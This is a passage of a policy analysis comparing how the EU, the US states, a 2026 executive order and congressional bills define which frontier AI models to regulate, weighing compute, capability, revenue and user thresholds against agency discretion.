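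The Commission can also raise or lower the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' Council objects. Article 51 lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change. This procedure makes the European threshold easier to update than most American ones.

### The American line at 10^26

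President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere, at 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but three states have since put the same number into law.

California's law, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer is a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The amended version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two thresholds, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed on July 6, 2026. The New York and Illinois laws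 take effect on January 1, 2027.

According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, New York's original definition covered a model only if it took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute to train. Cheaper chips would have weakened the cost requirement without any amendment to the law. If chips become 1.3 times more cost-effective each year, a training run that costs $120 million today would cost about $92 million next year and fall outside the law, even though it would produce the same model.

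The original definition also covered models distilled from a frontier model if they cost more than $5 million in compute. It would therefore have covered some small student models that fall below a compute threshold their teacher exceeded. Lawmakers removed this provision in March 2026, when they amended the law to match California's more closely. The rules are now simpler and more consistent for developers, but they no longer cover a distilled model unless its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

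The 10^26 threshold may already miss some of the models that matter most, since most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less compute than that. A large enough company that has trained one frontier model still has to publish a safety framework, but the law requires that framework to cover only its frontier models. Unless the company voluntarily applied the framework to everything it builds, the law would regulate an inefficient model and leave out a better one that took less compute.

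California's Department of Technology will have to deal with this in its first recommendations, due by January 1, 2027. It must keep the definition focused on models at the frontier of AI development, which may now require a test of ability. It must also aim for a definition that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify, which favors compute. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues in its introduction that California's decisions will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

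### What the states leave to developers

The state laws use compute to choose whom to regulate but don't specify which abilities are dangerous. They require large developers to write, publish and follow their own capability thresholds. A company could base its thresholds on human skill tiers, whole-task tests or any of the other measures.

This makes voluntary thresholds legally binding. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one if a large developer fails to follow its own framework. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state to do so.

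The penalties also give companies a reason to write vague thresholds. Suppose one company promises to act when its model succeeds in three of 30 simulated attacks, and another promises to act when its model gives "significant" help to attackers. If both models succeed in four attacks and neither company acts, the first has clearly broken its promise, but the second can argue that the help wasn't significant. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework can't fix a weak threshold in that framework.

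The laws also still refer to human skill levels. All three states define catastrophic risk partly as the risk that a model gives "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition excludes information that the public can already get in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A company therefore can't excuse its model because a competitor's model gives the same help. This avoids the gradual increase in risk that Meta's "net new" rule could allow.

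### A classified cyber threshold

The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, directs officials to develop classified benchmarks of AI models' cyber abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision. The order doesn't mention training compute.

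Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a mandatory licensing system.

In August, the administration showed the resulting framework to a group of companies but decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it applies to closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose national security risks, but that officials had not clearly defined either condition, according to a person familiar with the briefing. Models with downloadable weights appear to be exempt, even though nobody can recall them once they are public and some come from Chinese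 companies that particularly worry Washington.

There are good reasons to keep parts of such a test secret. If developers don't know the threshold or the questions, they can't train a model to score just below the threshold or train it on the questions. Realistic cyber tests may also contain unknown software flaws or information about how the government attacks and defends networks. However, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) found it unclear whether the framework was withheld for national security reasons.

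Because it is secret, the threshold also fails two of California's tests. A developer can't work out for itself whether a planned model will qualify, and outsiders can't check whether the NSA treats similar models alike. Companies included in the discussions have an advantage over those left out. Smaller developers told Nolan that customers might prefer "government-approved" models from the large companies, even though approval isn't legally required.

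These drawbacks matter more because participation may not be purely voluntary in practice. Forlini reports that in June the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company on security before they returned. A developer may reasonably doubt that it can ignore a voluntary review when officials have other ways to stop a release. Yet because the order requires nothing, a company that disagrees with its classification may have little to challenge in court.

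The government could publish the threshold and still keep much of the benefit of secrecy by hiding the questions. For instance, it could identify one existing model above the line and one below it, which would give developers a rough idea of where they stand. It could also publish the test's general design and the results for released models, as the UK AI Security Institute does with its cyber ranges. Outsiders could then look for inconsistencies without learning how to carry out an attack.

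The order's measure probably tracks real danger better than a compute count does, but only for cyberattacks. A specialized biology model could be extremely dangerous and still fail every cyber test.

### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have three major proposals for regulating advanced AI, and none is law yet. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

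The *FRONTIER Act*, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, defines a frontier model much as the states do, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. It divides developers into three tiers. Companies in the top tier would have to hire a licensed independent organization to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

The bill's standard for that judgment is a version of estimated harm. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The bill gives no numbers, so a small difference between experts could reverse the result. Suppose a model brings $10 billion a year in benefits and might cause a $1 trillion disaster. At a yearly probability of 0.5%, the expected loss is $5 billion and the safeguards pass. At 1.5%, the expected loss is $15 billion and they fail. Forecasters have differed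 in their estimates of the risk of an epidemic by far more than a factor of three.

The same version drops the states' phrase "expert-level" and instead covers weapons help that "is not publicly available". A court would not have to decide what an expert would know, but it might have to decide whether help from a competitor's chatbot counts as publicly available.

In an emergency, the commerce secretary could suspend a model based on a finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, rather than on a fixed threshold, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the bill. An initial order would expire after 45 days. The developer could demand a fast hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. Because the order is temporary and the developer can contest it quickly, officials can act on weaker evidence than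 a permanent ban would require.

Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act without its original Republican co-leader, Jay Obernolte. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with two other proposals. The revised bill has no binding federal safety standards and, unlike the July version, would not override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before the companies released them or used them internally.

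A licensing law needs a more accurate definition of a covered model than the July FRONTIER Act does, because wrongly covering a harmless model could keep it off the market instead of just creating paperwork. It also needs a way to cover dangerous models that its main trigger misses, a power the European Commission has.

The SAFE AI Act would also let the regulator require companies to set and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to AI development. To enforce a limit on capability growth, the regulator would need something like a composite score, measured the same way each time. A limit on inputs would be easier to check but could miss gains in efficiency.

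Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If training efficiency triples each year, a developer could by then use about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to match a model that had needed 10^26. A compute threshold in a law with that delay would then be out of date when it took effect.

### Measuring the company instead of the model

A law can also base its trigger on the developer's revenue, spending or number of users. These can show whether a company can afford audits and how many people its mistakes would affect, but they don't measure what a model can do.

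Revenue is easy to check because companies already report it to tax authorities and investors. It is a poor measure for young AI companies, which can spend billions of dollars before they sell much. Suppose a company raises $3 billion, earns nothing, and trains a model above 10^26 operations. California would treat it as a frontier developer, which must publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents. With no revenue, it would not count as a large frontier developer, so it would not need a safety framework.

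A test based on the previous calendar year's revenue also lags behind a company's growth. A company that earned $400 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027 would not count as "large" in California until January 2028.

The July FRONTIER Act measures revenue and AI spending together over the previous 36 months and updates the result every month. The two higher tiers require a company to pass both tests:

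| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post on the bill, estimates that the top tier contains about five companies. It praises the bill for closing a loophole in an earlier draft, under which a well-funded laboratory with no revenue would have had no duties. The fix is incomplete because the next tier up also requires revenue. The $3 billion laboratory would now have the basic duties, but it would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent. Requiring either enough spending or enough revenue, instead of both, would solve this.

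The number of users measures a model's reach. The EU presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A user threshold makes sense for harms that grow with use, such as those from bad medical advice. It doesn't help with models that companies use only internally, or with weapons attacks, for which a single user might be enough.

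Unlike any measure of a model, a company-based trigger has the advantage that it can cover the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and large groups of agents, even if no single model crosses a threshold. All three played a part in the break-in at Hugging Face. But a company-based trigger would miss a small company with a dangerous specialized model, so it can't replace a measure of ability.

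### How many models a fixed line will cover

A regulator also has to handle all the models its trigger selects. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed different compute thresholds by the end of 2028. They projected that the total computing power available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training models for release. They divided that share among large and small models using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of training compute.

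| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The number of new models above each fixed threshold also rises every year. But for a threshold that is always a tenth of the largest training run so far, the median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year, with a range of 6 to 35.

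The totals in the table are cumulative, while the last forecast is yearly. An increase from 30 models to 165 in under four years averages about 37 new models a year above 10^25, more than twice as many as under the relative threshold. An agency with enough staff to examine 15 models a year could keep up under the relative threshold but not under the 10^25 threshold.

A law could cover fewer or more models than the forecasts count. Some models will be available only outside Europe or the United States, and some may not count as general-purpose. But the data includes only notable models, so the true number above each threshold could be higher. The forecasts also came before the recent gains in training efficiency. If other developers have followed Anthropic in building leading models with less than 10^26 FLOP, fewer models may exceed that threshold than Kumar and Manning expected.

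A relative threshold is harder for developers to apply than a fixed one. Suppose the threshold is one-tenth of the largest known training run. If that run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10^25, and a company that starts a run of 8 × 10^25 is covered. If a rival finishes a run of 10^27 the next month, the threshold rises to 10^26 and the company's model is no longer covered. The company could not have predicted this, because developers often keep the size of their runs secret. A regulator could solve most of the problem by publishing a fixed number once a year, based on confidential reports from developers.

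That would make the workload predictable. But like any threshold that rises with the leading models, it would gradually stop covering models that are still as dangerous as before.

### Fixed numbers or an agency's judgment

The remaining choice is how much of the trigger lawmakers should write into a statute and how much they should leave to an agency. Current laws and proposals give very different answers:

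| Law or proposal | Who can change the coverage threshold |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | The state legislature, after recommendations from an agency |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | A Commerce Department official, who can only raise it |
| June 2026 executive order | The director of the NSA |

A fixed number is predictable, so companies can plan around it. Judges can apply it without AI expertise, and officials can't quietly relax it for a company they favor. It also costs little to enforce. California's legislators seem to have valued this limit on officials' discretion. An early version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered, but according to the California State Assembly, lawmakers replaced that power with annual recommendations to the legislature.

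The disadvantage is that legislatures are slow. A 2025 federal bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* would have let the energy secretary propose a new definition to replace its 10^26 threshold, but Congress would have had to approve the change.

The July FRONTIER Act is faster but allows only increases. The official must review the thresholds at least every two years, taking better algorithms and hardware into account, and can raise them with 180 days' notice. But better algorithms let models reach the same abilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower the thresholds. Raising them would keep the number of covered companies manageable but leave out more of the models the bill is meant to cover.

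The best argument for letting an agency set standards is that no fixed number will always mark the point at which a model becomes dangerous. An agency could apply a rule such as "able to take over a well-defended network without human help" and replace its tests for this as models and defenses improve. It could also combine several measures, which a single number in a statute can't do.

That flexibility gives companies more opportunities to influence the rules. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, Khan (2026) warns that an agency that keeps revising its own standards is continually open to pressure from the companies that know most about the technology. US law offers some protection, because agencies making binding rules normally have to publish a proposal, accept public comments and give reasons for the final version. The NSA's secret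 threshold involves none of these steps, which take time but also make a rule easier to defend in court.

Standards also depend on definitions that may not exist yet. Khan notes that OpenAI's proposal relies on the term "severe risk" without defining it, and that evaluators have no agreed way to measure loss of control or self-improvement in AI systems. She compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

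Europe's combination of a number and a standard avoids some of these problems. Most developers can tell from their compute whether the rules will apply, and the Commission can use evidence of a model's abilities to cover models below the compute threshold or exempt models above it. This combination works only if the Commission has enough skilled staff to find dangerous models below the threshold and test claims for exemption. Khan raises a similar concern about OpenAI's proposal, which would let developers release a model if the government's evaluators missed their deadline. If the agency were short of staff, that standard would have no effect, while a fixed number would still apply.
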